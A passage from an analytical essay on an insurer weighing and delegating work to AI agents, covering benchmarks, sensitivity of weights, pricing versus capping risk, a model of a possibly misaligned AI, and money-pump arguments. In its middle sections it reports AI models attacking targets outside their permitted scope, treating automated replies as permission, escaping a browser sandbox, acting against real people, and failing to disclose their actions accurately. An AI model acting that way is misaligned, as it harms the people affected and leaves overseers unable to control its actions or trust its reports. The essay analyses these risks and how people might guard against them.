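| BFCL | 53.6% | 53.9% | $0.083 | $0.076 |

Letting models request profiles of their peers lowered the average cost slightly on all three benchmarks, and the changes in quality were too small to distinguish from chance. This may be partly because the models delegated less. On GAIA they delegated 0.19 subtasks per task, compared with 0.41 when they knew only their peers' names. When they did delegate, they chose the peer with the best record for the skill 29.5% of the time, up from 14.2%. Putting descriptions in the instructions worked less well, and models then chose the best peer between 7.5% and 20.8% of the time.

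Counting each model's best result with information about peers, seven of the 11 models improved on both quality and cost on BFCL, four on GAIA and two on τ-bench. But each model had four chances to beat a single run without the information. If the information had no effect, and quality and cost varied independently, about four to six models would still improve on both by luck on each benchmark, depending on how one picks the best result. The strongest sign of a real benefit is that six of the seven improvements on BFCL came from profiles on request, where luck would give about three. On GAIA and τ-bench, however, the frontier formed by all 11 models covered a slightly smaller area with profiles on request than with names alone.

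The differences between models were larger. When it could request profiles, Gemini 3 Flash improved from 40.6% to 57.1% on GAIA, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worse on GAIA with every kind of information. Some models also favoured models from their own maker. GPT-5.5 passed work to the other OpenAI model 3.65 times as often as expected by chance, though this figure is based on only 52 cases. A firm that lets its AI delegator set the weights may therefore end up favouring one supplier without anyone at the firm having decided to.

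The benchmark itself implicitly gives cost no weight, because it defines the best peer for a skill as the one with the highest success rate, whatever that peer charges. A model that sensibly chose a peer that was nearly as good and much cheaper would be marked wrong. Gao and colleagues' estimate that perfect delegation could raise quality by 15 to 31 points also ignores cost.

### How far a weight can move

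Sensitivity analysis measures how far a weight can move before a different agent wins. If x has the highest score S and y is a rival, the weight on objective i must change by

(S(x) − S(y)) / (fᵢ(y) − fᵢ(x))

before the two tie. A negative result means that the weight must fall. The smallest change in each direction, over all rivals, gives the limits.

At λ = 1 and μ = 12, where B led with 61.6 to E's 61 and C's 60, C ties with B if μ falls by 1.6/1.8, or about 0.9, and E ties with B if μ rises by 0.6/0.2, or 3. These are the thresholds of 11.1 and 15 from before. The same calculation for λ gives wider limits:

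| Weight | Current value | B wins between | Room below | Room above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ, points per dollar | 1 | 0.55 and 2.67 | 45% | 167% |
| μ, points per thousand files | 12 | 11.1 and 15 | 7% | 25% |

The insurer should therefore spend most of its time on the value of closed files and little on the value of a dollar. But changing one weight at a time can make a choice look safer than it is. B still wins if λ alone falls to 0.6 or μ alone falls to 11.5. If both fall that far, D wins by 63.8 to 63.3.

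*Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* recommends such tests for settling disagreements within a group. In its example, four criteria have weights of 25%, 50%, 10% and 15%, and the top option leads by 85 to 78.5. When the weights change to 20%, 60%, 10% and 10%, the second option leads by 83 to 82.5. People who disagree by this much still need to discuss the choice, but if the same option had won both times, they could have agreed on it without agreeing on the weights.

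The insurer should test its measurements in the same way. B leads E by only 0.6 points, so the lead disappears if B's true success rate is 67.4% instead of 68%. A test on 200 claims has a standard error of more than three points, so at these weights, testing B and E on more claims may be more useful than discussing μ further.

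## Whether the risk of handing over authority should be priced or capped

The insurer counts the client files an agent can read because the agent might misuse them, but its table has no figures for how likely misuse is or how much damage it would do. Some would have the insurer price this risk by estimating the expected loss and accepting the risk whenever the agent brings in more than that. Others would cap it by setting a maximum on the agent's authority, however much money more authority would save. This resembles the general choice between weights and limits, but it is harder because the insurer may not know whether an agent is pursuing the goals it was given.

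### An AI that may be friend or foe

Fudenberg and Liang (2026), in *Friend or Foe*, analyse a delegator that must decide which people get a treatment that helps some and harms others. It gains 1 for each person the treatment helps, loses 1 for each it harms, and gets 0 for anyone it leaves untreated. The delegator knows what share of each group would benefit (the base rate) but can't tell which members would. An AI with more data may be able to. An aligned AI selects people to maximise the delegator's payoff, and a misaligned one selects them to minimise it. The delegator doesn't know which kind it has.

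The delegator controls how many people in each group get the treatment and what data the AI sees, while the AI selects who gets treated. Fudenberg and Liang focus on these controls because an organisation can often count an AI's decisions even when it can't check the reasoning behind them. They judge each arrangement by its best case, in which the AI is aligned and the data are as helpful as the restrictions allow, and its worst case, in which the AI is misaligned and the data help it do the most harm.

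Suppose the insurer lets an AI choose which claims to pay at once, without an investigation. Paying a valid claim this way saves $100, and paying an invalid one loses $100. All other claims go to the clerks as before, for a payoff of 0. In one group of 100 claims, 40 are valid, so the base rate is 40%.

- If the insurer ignores the AI, its best policy is to pay no claims at once, which yields 0 in both cases. Paying all of them would lose $2,000.
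- If it relies on the AI fully, the AI picks 40 claims. At best all 40 are valid and the insurer gains $4,000, or 0.4 per claim in units of $100. At worst all 40 are invalid and it loses $4,000, or 0.4 per claim.
- If it lets the AI pick only 20 claims, it gains or loses $2,000.

The frontier of best-case against worst-case payoffs is therefore a straight line with a slope of −1, so each extra dollar the insurer could gain puts another dollar at risk. The quota still protects the insurer, because without one a misaligned AI could pay all 60 invalid claims.

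To choose a point on the frontier, Fudenberg and Liang use a criterion that the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed in 1951:

value = η × (worst-case payoff) + (1 − η) × (best-case payoff),

where η is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses caution. Full reliance on the AI for this group has a value of 0.4 × (1 − 2η), which is positive only if η is below one half. The insurer should therefore ignore the AI until the weight on the best case passes one half, and then rely on it fully. With unrestricted inputs, as Fudenberg and Liang point out, no intermediate quota does strictly better than both extremes. An insurer that thought there was a 10% chance of the worst case and a 90% chance of the best could set η at 0.1, and the formula would give its expected payoff. But the criterion doesn't require the insurer to know any probability.

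### What restricting the inputs changes

The insurer can get a better tradeoff by limiting what the AI learns. It might show the AI evidence that can confirm a claim, such as an invoice the vet has verified, but withhold fraud warnings that mark a claim as almost certainly false. This makes it harder for a misaligned AI to find invalid claims to pay, while still letting an aligned AI find valid ones.

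In the model, the insurer sets a lower bound on the chance that a claim is valid, given anything the AI might see. For the group with a 40% base rate, the results are:

| Lower bound | Claims the AI pays, out of 100 | Best case | Worst case | Best-case gain per dollar at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | +$4,000 | −$4,000 | $1 |
| 25% | 20 | +$2,000 | −$1,000 | $2 |
| 33% | 10 | +$1,000 | −$333 | $3 |
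| 40% (the data reveal nothing) | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

With a bound of 25%, the data can at best identify 20 claims as certainly valid. The other 80 then include 20 valid ones, which is exactly 25%. At worst, the AI pays 20 claims of which only five are valid, so the insurer gains $500 on those five and loses $1,500 on the other 15.

For a group with a base rate p below one half, the model implies that the best lower bound is

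1 − √((1 − p) / (2η)),

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. The bound rises with η until it reaches p, where the AI has nothing useful left to learn and the insurer stops relying on it. For the 40% group, this happens when η is about 0.83. Restricting inputs therefore lets a much more cautious insurer use the AI, since with unrestricted inputs it would have stopped at 0.5.

The insurer restricts evidence on only one side, depending on whether most claims in a group are valid. When most are invalid, the AI may learn anything that shows a claim to be valid, but the insurer limits how clearly it can see that one is invalid. When most are valid, the insurer would pay them all without the AI, so the AI is useful for finding the invalid ones. The insurer then lets it see conclusive evidence against a claim and limits the evidence in favour.

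Reliance begins in the groups whose base rates are closest to one half. With the best input restrictions, the delegator relies on the AI for a group if

η < 1 / (1 + 2 × |p − ½|).

Fudenberg and Liang's medical example has three age groups with base rates of 44%, 70% and 10%, for which the formula gives cut-offs of about 0.90, 0.71 and 0.56. A very cautious hospital would use the AI only for the 44% group, then add the 70% group and finally the 10% group as it became less cautious. When the base rate is near one half, the restrictions can keep even a misaligned AI's selections close to a coin toss. In the 10% group, the lower bound can't exceed 10%, so a misaligned AI can always choose people who will almost certainly not benefit.

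The threshold of one half applies only when gains and losses are equal. If paying an invalid claim cost the insurer $300 instead of $100, paying a claim at once would make sense only if its chance of being valid was above 75%. Relying fully on the AI for the 40% group, with unrestricted inputs, would then risk $12,000 to gain $4,000. The insurer would accept this only if η was below 0.25.

Suppose the insurer caps its worst-case loss at $1,000 per 100 claims. If it controls only the quota, it can let the AI pay ten claims and gain at most $1,000. If it also sets a 25% lower bound on the inputs, it can let the AI pay 20 claims and gain up to $2,000 under the same cap. Fudenberg and Liang therefore caution against relying on quotas alone, which limit the insurer's exposure without increasing what it can gain for a given worst-case loss.

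The cap also implies a price for risk, because tolerating one more dollar of worst-case loss would let the insurer gain about $1.14 more in the best case. An insurer with no cap and an η of about 0.53 would choose the same arrangement. Every point on this frontier corresponds to some η, because Fudenberg and Liang allow the delegator to randomise. Pricing and capping can therefore lead to the same decision in their model, and the choice between them in practice depends on what the delegator knows about the harm.

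### The case for a price

Supporters of pricing argue that a cap never removes the risk. A limit of 500 client files still allows an agent to leak 500, and a maximum failure rate of 1% allows one failure in a hundred. Even keeping the claims with the clerks leaves some risk, since clerks also make mistakes and leak files. Whoever sets a cap therefore accepts some probability of harm in return for some benefit, which implies a price that the insurer could calculate and question.

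Suppose the insurer rejects an agent that would save it $20,000 a year because the agent has a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of causing a serious leak. Rejecting the agent makes sense only if a leak would cost at least $20 million. If a leak would cost $2 million, the insurer gives up $20,000 to avoid an expected loss of $2,000. It could probably protect its clients better by accepting the agent and spending the savings on security.

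*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) supports this reasoning for particular kinds of task. It argues that delegating them to a moderately misaligned AI can be rational if the AI's better information or wider reach brings large enough gains. But it proves that universal delegation requires near-perfect alignment when the delegator and the AI have different values and face the same distribution of problems. An insurer that prices risk could therefore let an agent settle pet claims and still refuse to let it run the company.

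### The case for a cap

Critics of pricing reply that an average can hide rare but severe harm. Suppose agent P loses $1 on every claim, while agent Q has a one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 million on each claim and otherwise loses nothing. Both lose $1 per claim on average. If the insurer has 100,000 claims a year and reserves of $500,000, P costs it $100,000 a year, but Q has a 9.5% chance of bankrupting it each year.

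Risk managers often look at the tail instead of the overall average, for example at the average loss in the worst 1% of cases. This is $1 for P and $100 for Q, still far below a million-dollar loss. A cap on the chance of ruin is more direct. If the insurer accepts at most a 1% chance a year of losing more than its reserves, it can give Q about 10,000 claims a year.

The insurer also has to know that Q's failure rate is one in a million, and it can't learn this from ordinary testing. If an agent handles 200 test claims without a serious failure, its failure rate could still be as high as 1.5% at the usual 95% confidence level. The expected loss could be anything from nothing to $15,000 per claim, so the insurer has no usable price. To show that the rate is below one in a million, it would need about three million clean tests. The insurer can cap access without any of these numbers, because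 an agent can't leak a file it can't open.

Some harm is also irreversible. The insurer can correct a wrong settlement, but it can't make a leaked medical record private again. This makes waiting more valuable. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an agent is unsafe. If it is safe, giving it full authority is worth $100,000 a year for five years. If it is unsafe, it will cause a leak in the first year, with a total loss of $2 million. The expected value of handing over authority now is

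0.9 × $500,000 − 0.1 × $2,000,000 = $250,000.

This would pass a simple price test. But if a one-year trial with little authority would show whether the agent is safe, waiting is worth 0.9 × $400,000 = $360,000. If, however, the insurer could undo the damage for $500,000, handing over authority now would be worth $400,000, so waiting would be a mistake.

Pricing the risk leads the insurer to choose the trial without a separate rule, if it includes waiting among its options and has a fair idea of the 10%. A temporary cap gives it much of the same protection without that estimate. Fudenberg and Liang leave this question to future work, since their delegator decides only once. They note that early delegation could reveal whether an AI is aligned, but could also cause early harm.

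Caps therefore seem best suited to harm that is permanent and too rare to measure, such as a mass leak of client files. Prices work better for wrong settlements, which happen often enough to measure and which the insurer can usually correct.

### Agents that went beyond their scope

Tests in 2026 showed how far the measured risk can depend on the setting. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran security tests on OpenAI models in a simulation, with the safeguards that normally block attacks switched off. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed an attack outside the permitted scope in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. AISI also says in its own summary that GPT-6 Astra did this more often than earlier OpenAI models.

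If a delegator accepted these rates as accurate, a 10% cap would exclude GPT-6 Astra and admit the other two. Pricing the risk would probably also lead the delegator to reject GPT-6 Astra. If one such attack did $100,000 of damage, GPT-6 Astra would need to be worth $22,900 more per run than GPT-5.6 Sol to make up for its higher rate.

But the rates don't carry over directly to ordinary work. The main limitation, according to AISI, is that the models may have behaved differently after spotting signs of a simulation. OpenAI also found the opposite pattern in realistic browsing and office settings, where its safety overview reports that GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, such as unauthorised transactions.

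Both findings can be right, and averaging them can mislead. Suppose 99% of a firm's tasks are office work, in which GPT-6 Astra oversteps its limits 0.1% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.5%. The other 1% are security tasks, in which they overstep at the rates AISI measured. Overall, GPT-6 Astra would overstep in 0.39% of tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol in 0.56%. GPT-6 Astra has the lower average, although it is more than four times as likely to overstep in security work, where the damage could be greatest. The firm could correct for this by pricing each kind of harm separately or setting a separate cap for security work.

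AISI's results also show that an instruction is a weak cap. When AISI changed the instructions to confine GPT-6 Astra to a list of local systems, the model still sometimes completed attacks on simulated targets on the internet. It often asked for permission first and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. An insurer that requires approval for large payments therefore needs a person to answer each request and a payment system that blocks the money until that person approves it.

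Fudenberg and Liang's model assumes that the AI can't exceed its quota, which is a substantial assumption for an agent with access to tools. During an AISI cyber evaluation that compared seven models over 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI has suggested that isolating and monitoring agents may be necessary to prevent harm, but that both could become less reliable as models improve. Even a technical cap therefore has some chance of failing, as supporters of pricing would expect.

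The chance that barriers will fail is hard to estimate. AISI spent five months building a simulated company network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it finished. If specialists can be this far off, an insurer should be cautious about a price based on its own guess about how well its barriers will hold.

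### The release that OpenAI shelved

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal alignment tests. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation. The model also fell short in reporting its work to users, and in some tests it failed to disclose its actions accurately.

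OpenAI used a threshold when it decided not to launch GPT-6.1 Astra. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes the model as more capable at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing one. Those gains could have offset its more frequent overstepping in a weighted score, but not under OpenAI's threshold.

Supporters of pricing can point to another of Jain's remarks, that in safety and alignment "there's a trade-off". Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes this as a trade-off between making a model more persistent and preventing unsafe or unauthorised behaviour. Someone at OpenAI had to decide how much persistence to give up for a lower risk, so the bar probably reflects an exchange rate between persistence and risk. None of the three accounts gives the bar as a number, so an outsider can't check whether a later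 model clears the same bar. This removes one of the main advantages of limits over weights.

OpenAI also uses thresholds that impose conditions instead of blocking a model. After GPT-6 Astra, in tests, broke out of a web browser's protections and took full control of a hardened operating system, OpenAI concluded that the model had reached what it calls the "critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI therefore needed safeguards against both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model. An insurer could similarly let an agent open more than 500 files only if it logs every access and a clerk can cut it off.

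It also matters who sets the threshold. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company shouldn't be responsible for deciding whether to release a potentially dangerous product. The insurer has a similar conflict of interest, because it keeps the savings from an agent while its clients suffer much of the harm from a leak. Making the insurer liable for that harm would give it a reason to count the harm when choosing an agent. But a company can't pay for damage greater than its assets, so liability works least well for the largest losses. Clients therefore have good reason to want someone other than the insurer to set and enforce a cap on the risk of such losses.

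### When people check the AI's work

Requiring a person to approve an AI's decisions is a common way to cap its authority, but the protection depends on how carefully the person checks them. *Who Should Do What?*, a 2025 paper, models a coordinator that assigns each task to an AI, a human, or an AI whose work a human reviews. Human effort is costly in the model, and people adjust it to the AI's accuracy. The paper describes the outcome as a generalised Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own choice and one party's choices can restrict the options of others. It identifies conditions under which adaptive delegation leads to effective cooperation. In its numerical experiments, the method improved overall system performance within limits on accuracy and cost.

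A simple example shows why adaptive effort matters. Suppose the insurer's reviewers look harder when they expect more mistakes, and catch a share of the errors equal to five times the agent's error rate:

| Agent's error rate | Share of errors the reviewers catch | Errors that get through, per 100 claims |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 75% | 3.75 |
| 10% | 50% | 5.00 |
| 5% | 25% | 3.75 |
| 2% | 10% | 1.80 |

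If the insurer replaces an agent that makes errors on 15% of claims with one that makes errors on 10%, more errors reach its clients, because the reviewers relax faster than the agent improves. Clients end up better off than at the start only when the error rate falls below 5%. This result depends on how the reviewers are assumed to respond, and more conscientious reviewers might not relax at all.

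To price or cap the risk of an agent whose work is reviewed, the insurer needs to know both how accurate the agent is and how many of its errors the reviewers catch. It could measure the second by slipping claims with known errors into the reviewers' queue. If they catch too few, it could pay for more careful checking or send the riskiest claims directly to a clerk who has not seen the agent's answer.

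## What it costs to leave options unranked

An insurer that prefers neither C nor E may hire either one without going against its own values. The trouble starts when it makes the choice repeatedly. Suppose it has C at $6 per claim:

1. It swaps C for E, because it prefers neither.
2. C's provider offers to come back at $6.10. The insurer still prefers neither, so it swaps again.
3. It now has the agent it started with and pays 10 cents more per claim.

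Philosophers call this a money pump because the provider can repeat it. With the range of weights used earlier (5 to 20 points per thousand files), E is better than C at every weight only when C costs more than $19. The insurer could therefore lose up to $13 per claim in small steps. If E's price also gradually rises, the loss has no limit. Defenders of the single score use such cases to argue for completeness, the condition that a delegator can rank every pair of options.

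### What the money pump assumes

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, sets out what it takes to turn this story into an argument that rational preferences are complete. The simple version above needs four main premises:

- **Insensitivity.** The insurer prefers C at $6 to C at $6.10 but has no preference between E and either of them.
- **Free picking.** It isn't irrational to pick either of two unranked options.
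- **Separability.** Only the options still open matter to a choice, and those the insurer has already given up do not.
- **No needless payment.** It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free.

"Knowingly" means that the insurer knows the whole series of offers in advance. This condition is needed because losing money to someone who knows more is not a sign of irrationality.

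### Planning ahead

That knowledge also lets the insurer avoid this loss. Before the first swap, it can see that moving to E might lead to C at $6.10 and can't lead to anything it prefers to C at $6. A cautious insurer therefore keeps C. Gustafsson argues that rationality requires this caution, but then shows how someone could exploit it.

Suppose a broker announces up to four offers to an insurer that has C at $6, and will stop as soon as the insurer accepts one:

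| Offer | What the insurer gets if it accepts | What refusing could lead to | What a cautious insurer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | C at $6.10 | C at $6.20 or E at $5 | accepts |
| Second | C at $6.20 | E at $5 | either |
| Third | E at $5 | E at $5.10 or C at $6 | accepts |
| Fourth | E at $5.10 | C at $6 | either |

The insurer reasons backward from the fourth offer, where it has no preference and so might accept. Refusing the third offer could therefore leave it with E at $5.10, which is worse than E at $5, and could not lead to anything it prefers to E at $5. Being cautious, it accepts the third offer. At the second offer, it would have no preference between C at $6.20 and E at $5. Refusing the first offer could therefore leave it with C at $6.20, so it accepts C at $6.10. It would have kept C at $6 if it had refused all four offers.

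The third offer is the weak point, because an insurer that is certain it would turn down E at $5.10 seems to have nothing to be cautious about. Gustafsson replies that his case for caution doesn't depend on what the insurer expects to do. Once E at $5 is gone, taking E at $5.10 wouldn't be irrational, and what the insurer does later can't make its earlier refusal rational. Someone who controls their own next move may well find this unconvincing.

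Gustafsson's full argument also relies on ten assumptions, while his argument against cyclic preferences needs six. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, acknowledge that the argument for completeness requires more. *There are no coherence theorems*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that such conclusions are not theorems, because they depend on substantive assumptions that may be false. It also distinguishes the claim that rational preferences are complete from the claim, made in AI safety, that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will have complete preferences. So an AI delegator could have gaps in its preferences even if Gustafsson is right about rationality.

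Planning ahead is also limited in practice because real providers don't announce their future prices, so the insurer often can't see the second offer when it considers the first.

### Remembering and sticking to a plan

A simpler defence is never to choose anything worse than an option already turned down. An insurer that gave up C at $6 for E would then refuse C at $6.10 and stay with E. The rule needs no forecast, and it also protects against the four offers. After refusing E at $5, the insurer would refuse E at $5.10, and after refusing C at $6.10, it would refuse C at $6.20. It would therefore have no reason left to accept the first offer.

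The drawback of leaving options unranked is that past offers now affect the choice. Two insurers with the same values and the same current offers, E at $5 and C at $6.10, may have to act differently because only one of them was previously offered C at $6. This violates separability, and Gustafsson objects that the lost $6 offer is a sunk cost. But he also writes that his kind of argument doesn't aim to show that having the right preferences is useful. An insurer that mainly wants to avoid losses can adopt the rule as a policy without claiming that rationality demands it.

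The policy can still be awkward. If the insurer was using E three years ago and passed up an introductory offer of C at $5, it may not hire C at $6 today, even though the $5 offer is gone. It could let old refusals lapse after a year, but then C's provider could raise the price a little each year and win the work back. The policy also needs an exception for cases where every remaining option is worse than something the insurer once refused. An AI delegator that starts each session without a record of earlier ones cannot follow the policy.

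The other defence is to choose a plan and keep to it. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, an online discussion, describes this as looking at the whole sequence of offers, picking an end point that isn't a loss, and refusing any offer that leads elsewhere. Following the plan can require someone with cyclic preferences to act against their preference at the moment of choice, but an insurer with unranked options need not do so. If it plans to keep C at $6, then at the fourth offer it has no preference for E at $5.10 and can refuse to switch.

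Gustafsson examines six versions of sticking to a plan and rejects them all as replies to his arguments. He grants that following the plan unless one prefers to depart from it, which is one of the six, would block the argument for completeness if rationality required it. He denies that rationality requires it, because by the fourth offer the insurer has lost its only reason for not having planned to take E at $5.10, which was that E at $5 was available. This seems right, but it shows only that the insurer may abandon its plan, not that keeping to it is a mistake.

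Two other versions have clearer drawbacks. In the first, the insurer revises its preferences to fit its plan. If it moves to E and then accepts only weights of at least 11.5 points per thousand files, it will rank E above C at $6.10. Gustafsson counts this as support for his side, since the insurer escaped by closing the gap in its preferences. In the second, the insurer signs a long contract that removes the later choices. But the contract is another option with its own price, and it would also prevent the insurer from choosing agents that are really better.

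### Two sealed boxes

Unranked options cause a different problem when the delegator doesn't know which one it will get. The puzzle, which philosophers call opaque sweetening, goes back to *Take the sugar* (Hare, 2010). A fair coin decides which of two unranked options goes into which of two closed boxes, and someone then adds a dollar to one box. The question is whether a rational person must take the box with the dollar.

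The insurer could face this choice with two brokers. A coin toss it can't see has assigned C to one broker and E to the other, and the second broker gives a discount of a dollar per claim:

| Broker | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Full price | C at $6 | E at $5 |
| Discount | E at $4 | C at $5 |

The argument for the discount looks at the odds. Either broker gives the insurer an even chance of C or E, and the discount broker charges a dollar less for whichever it turns out to be. On average, both brokers settle 78% of claims and need access to 1,000 files, but one costs $5.50 and the other $4.50. The discount broker's average score is also one point higher at every permissible weight. Hare's own rule, prospectism, permits an option if it has the highest expected value on at least one complete ranking that fits the delegator's preferences. Here the discount wins on all of them, so the rule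 requires it. (Prospectism has had its own trouble with a weak form of money pump, to which Kaivanto (2016), in *Ensemble Prospectism*, proposes an immune refinement.)

The argument that the discount is merely permitted is based on considering each result of the toss separately. If the coin landed heads, the insurer is choosing between C at $6 and E at $4 and has no preference. If it landed tails, the insurer is choosing between E at $5 and C at $5 and again has no preference. The insurer therefore knows that it would have no preference if it saw the coin, so it seems odd that not seeing the coin should oblige it to have one.

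Francis and Gustafsson reply that people can't always adopt the attitude they know they would have with full information. Suppose a coin flip decides which of two brokers supplies C at $5 and which at $6. The insurer should be indifferent between the brokers until it sees the coin, even though it knows it won't be afterwards. Francis and Gustafsson also argue that a gamble's appeal should come from what is good about its possible outcomes. In the insurer's case, success and privacy favour the two brokers equally overall, and cost favours the discount.

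They also test the idea that a delegator should ignore every result in which it has no preference and go by the others. Suppose a die decides what each of three contracts provides, with E always at $5:

| Contract | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | C at $5 | E | C at $6 |
| Second | C at $6 | C at $5 | E |
| Third | E | C at $6 | C at $5 |

The first contract is better than the second on a 1 or 2, and otherwise the insurer has no preference between them. Likewise, the second is better than the third on a 3 or 4, and the third is better than the first on a 5 or 6. The idea therefore produces a cycle among three contracts with the same odds.

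The case for taking the dollar looks stronger when a delegator makes many such choices, because an insurer that always used the discount broker would get about the same mix of C and E for less money. *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017) also supports going by the odds. But every answer has some drawback, because according to an impossibility result in *Hard Choices Made Harder*, no decision theory for unranked options can satisfy all of a handful of independently plausible conditions. A delegator can leave C and E unranked and still rank some gambles on them, and one that compares only the final results can pass up a saving.

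The insurer can also lose the saving later. Suppose it hires the discount broker and then learns that it has E at $4. It may switch to the full-price broker and C at $6, since it prefers neither option. If it had found C at $5 instead, it could have switched to E at $5 for the same reason. If it always switches, it ends up with the full-price broker however the coin landed. The rule about options already turned down doesn't prevent this, because neither C at $6 nor E at $5 is worse than an agent the insurer is known to have refused. The insurer can prevent it by sticking to its original plan.

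### Passing work back and forth

Delegators that monitor their agents get new information of this kind all the time. In the delegation framework of Tomašev and colleagues, the delegator uses monitoring to update its estimates of each agent's chance of success, speed and cost. If another agent could now do the work sufficiently better, the delegator chooses again. A failed check, an overspent budget or an agent that stops responding can also trigger a new choice. The delegator may automatically reassign a reversible subtask that fails, but if irreversible, critical work fails, it must stop the task or refer the failure to a person.

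Tomašev and colleagues warn that a task may pass back and forth between marginally qualified agents. They suggest cooldown periods before agents can bid again, damped updates to agents' reputations, and fees that rise with frequent reassignment. They also want the delegator to account for the overhead of switching agents partway through a task.

Damping works best when the delegator has a ranking but noise keeps reversing it. Suppose C and E are exactly tied at the insurer's weights, and it tests both every week and gives the work to whichever scores higher. Chance alone would make it switch about every second week. If it instead gives the latest result a weight of 10% and its previous estimate 90%, successive estimates have a correlation of 0.9. With normally distributed errors, the lead then changes hands with a probability of

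arccos(0.9) / π ≈ 0.14,

or about one week in seven. The drawback is that the estimate takes nearly seven weeks to register half of a real decline.

Damping doesn't help an insurer that knows exactly how C and E perform and still prefers neither. A cooldown only slows the cycle. With one switch allowed per month, the insurer can still make six round trips a year, which at 10 cents each would add 60 cents to C's price.

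A switching cost seems more promising, but its effect depends on how the delegator counts it. Suppose each handover costs 20 cents for every claim still to be settled:

| Decision | What the insurer compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It has C at $6 and could move to E | E at $5.20 with C at $6 | no preference, so it may switch |
| It has E and could return to C at $6.10, counting only this handover | C at $6.30 with E at $5 | no preference, so it may switch |
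| The same decision, counting both handovers against the C it first had | C at $6.50 with C at $6 | worse, so it stays with E |

If the insurer counts each handover only once, the handover cost doesn't stop the cycle, because small differences by definition don't settle a choice between unranked options. The insurer would lose 50 cents per round trip instead of 10. If it compares the result with the agent it started with, the second switch is a loss, and C would have to come back at less than $5.60 to make the round trip worthwhile. This comparison also stops the insurer from going back to C at an unchanged $6, which the rule about refused options would allow. But it again makes the choice depend on the past, because the insurer has already spent the first 20 cents when it considers returning.

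Rising fees have the same weakness. A fee that quickly settles a near-tie may be far too small to settle a choice between unranked agents. If the fee starts at 20 cents per claim and doubles with each switch, an insurer with this range of weights that considers only the next fee could switch seven times and spend $25.40 per claim before an eighth switch became clearly worse than staying.

Wang considers arbitrary picking entirely appropriate in some hard choices with little at stake, and a delegator can allow it once without allowing it at every update. The insurer could pick freely when it first hires an agent, then move the work only if another agent is better at every permissible weight, even after counting the handover. Each move would then be an improvement, so no series of moves could leave the insurer worse off. This rule favours whichever agent got the work first, and that agent's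 provider could take advantage. For example, C's provider could gradually raise C's price to $19 without E ever becoming better at every permissible weight. The insurer would therefore also need to limit how far an agent's terms can worsen from those it first accepted.
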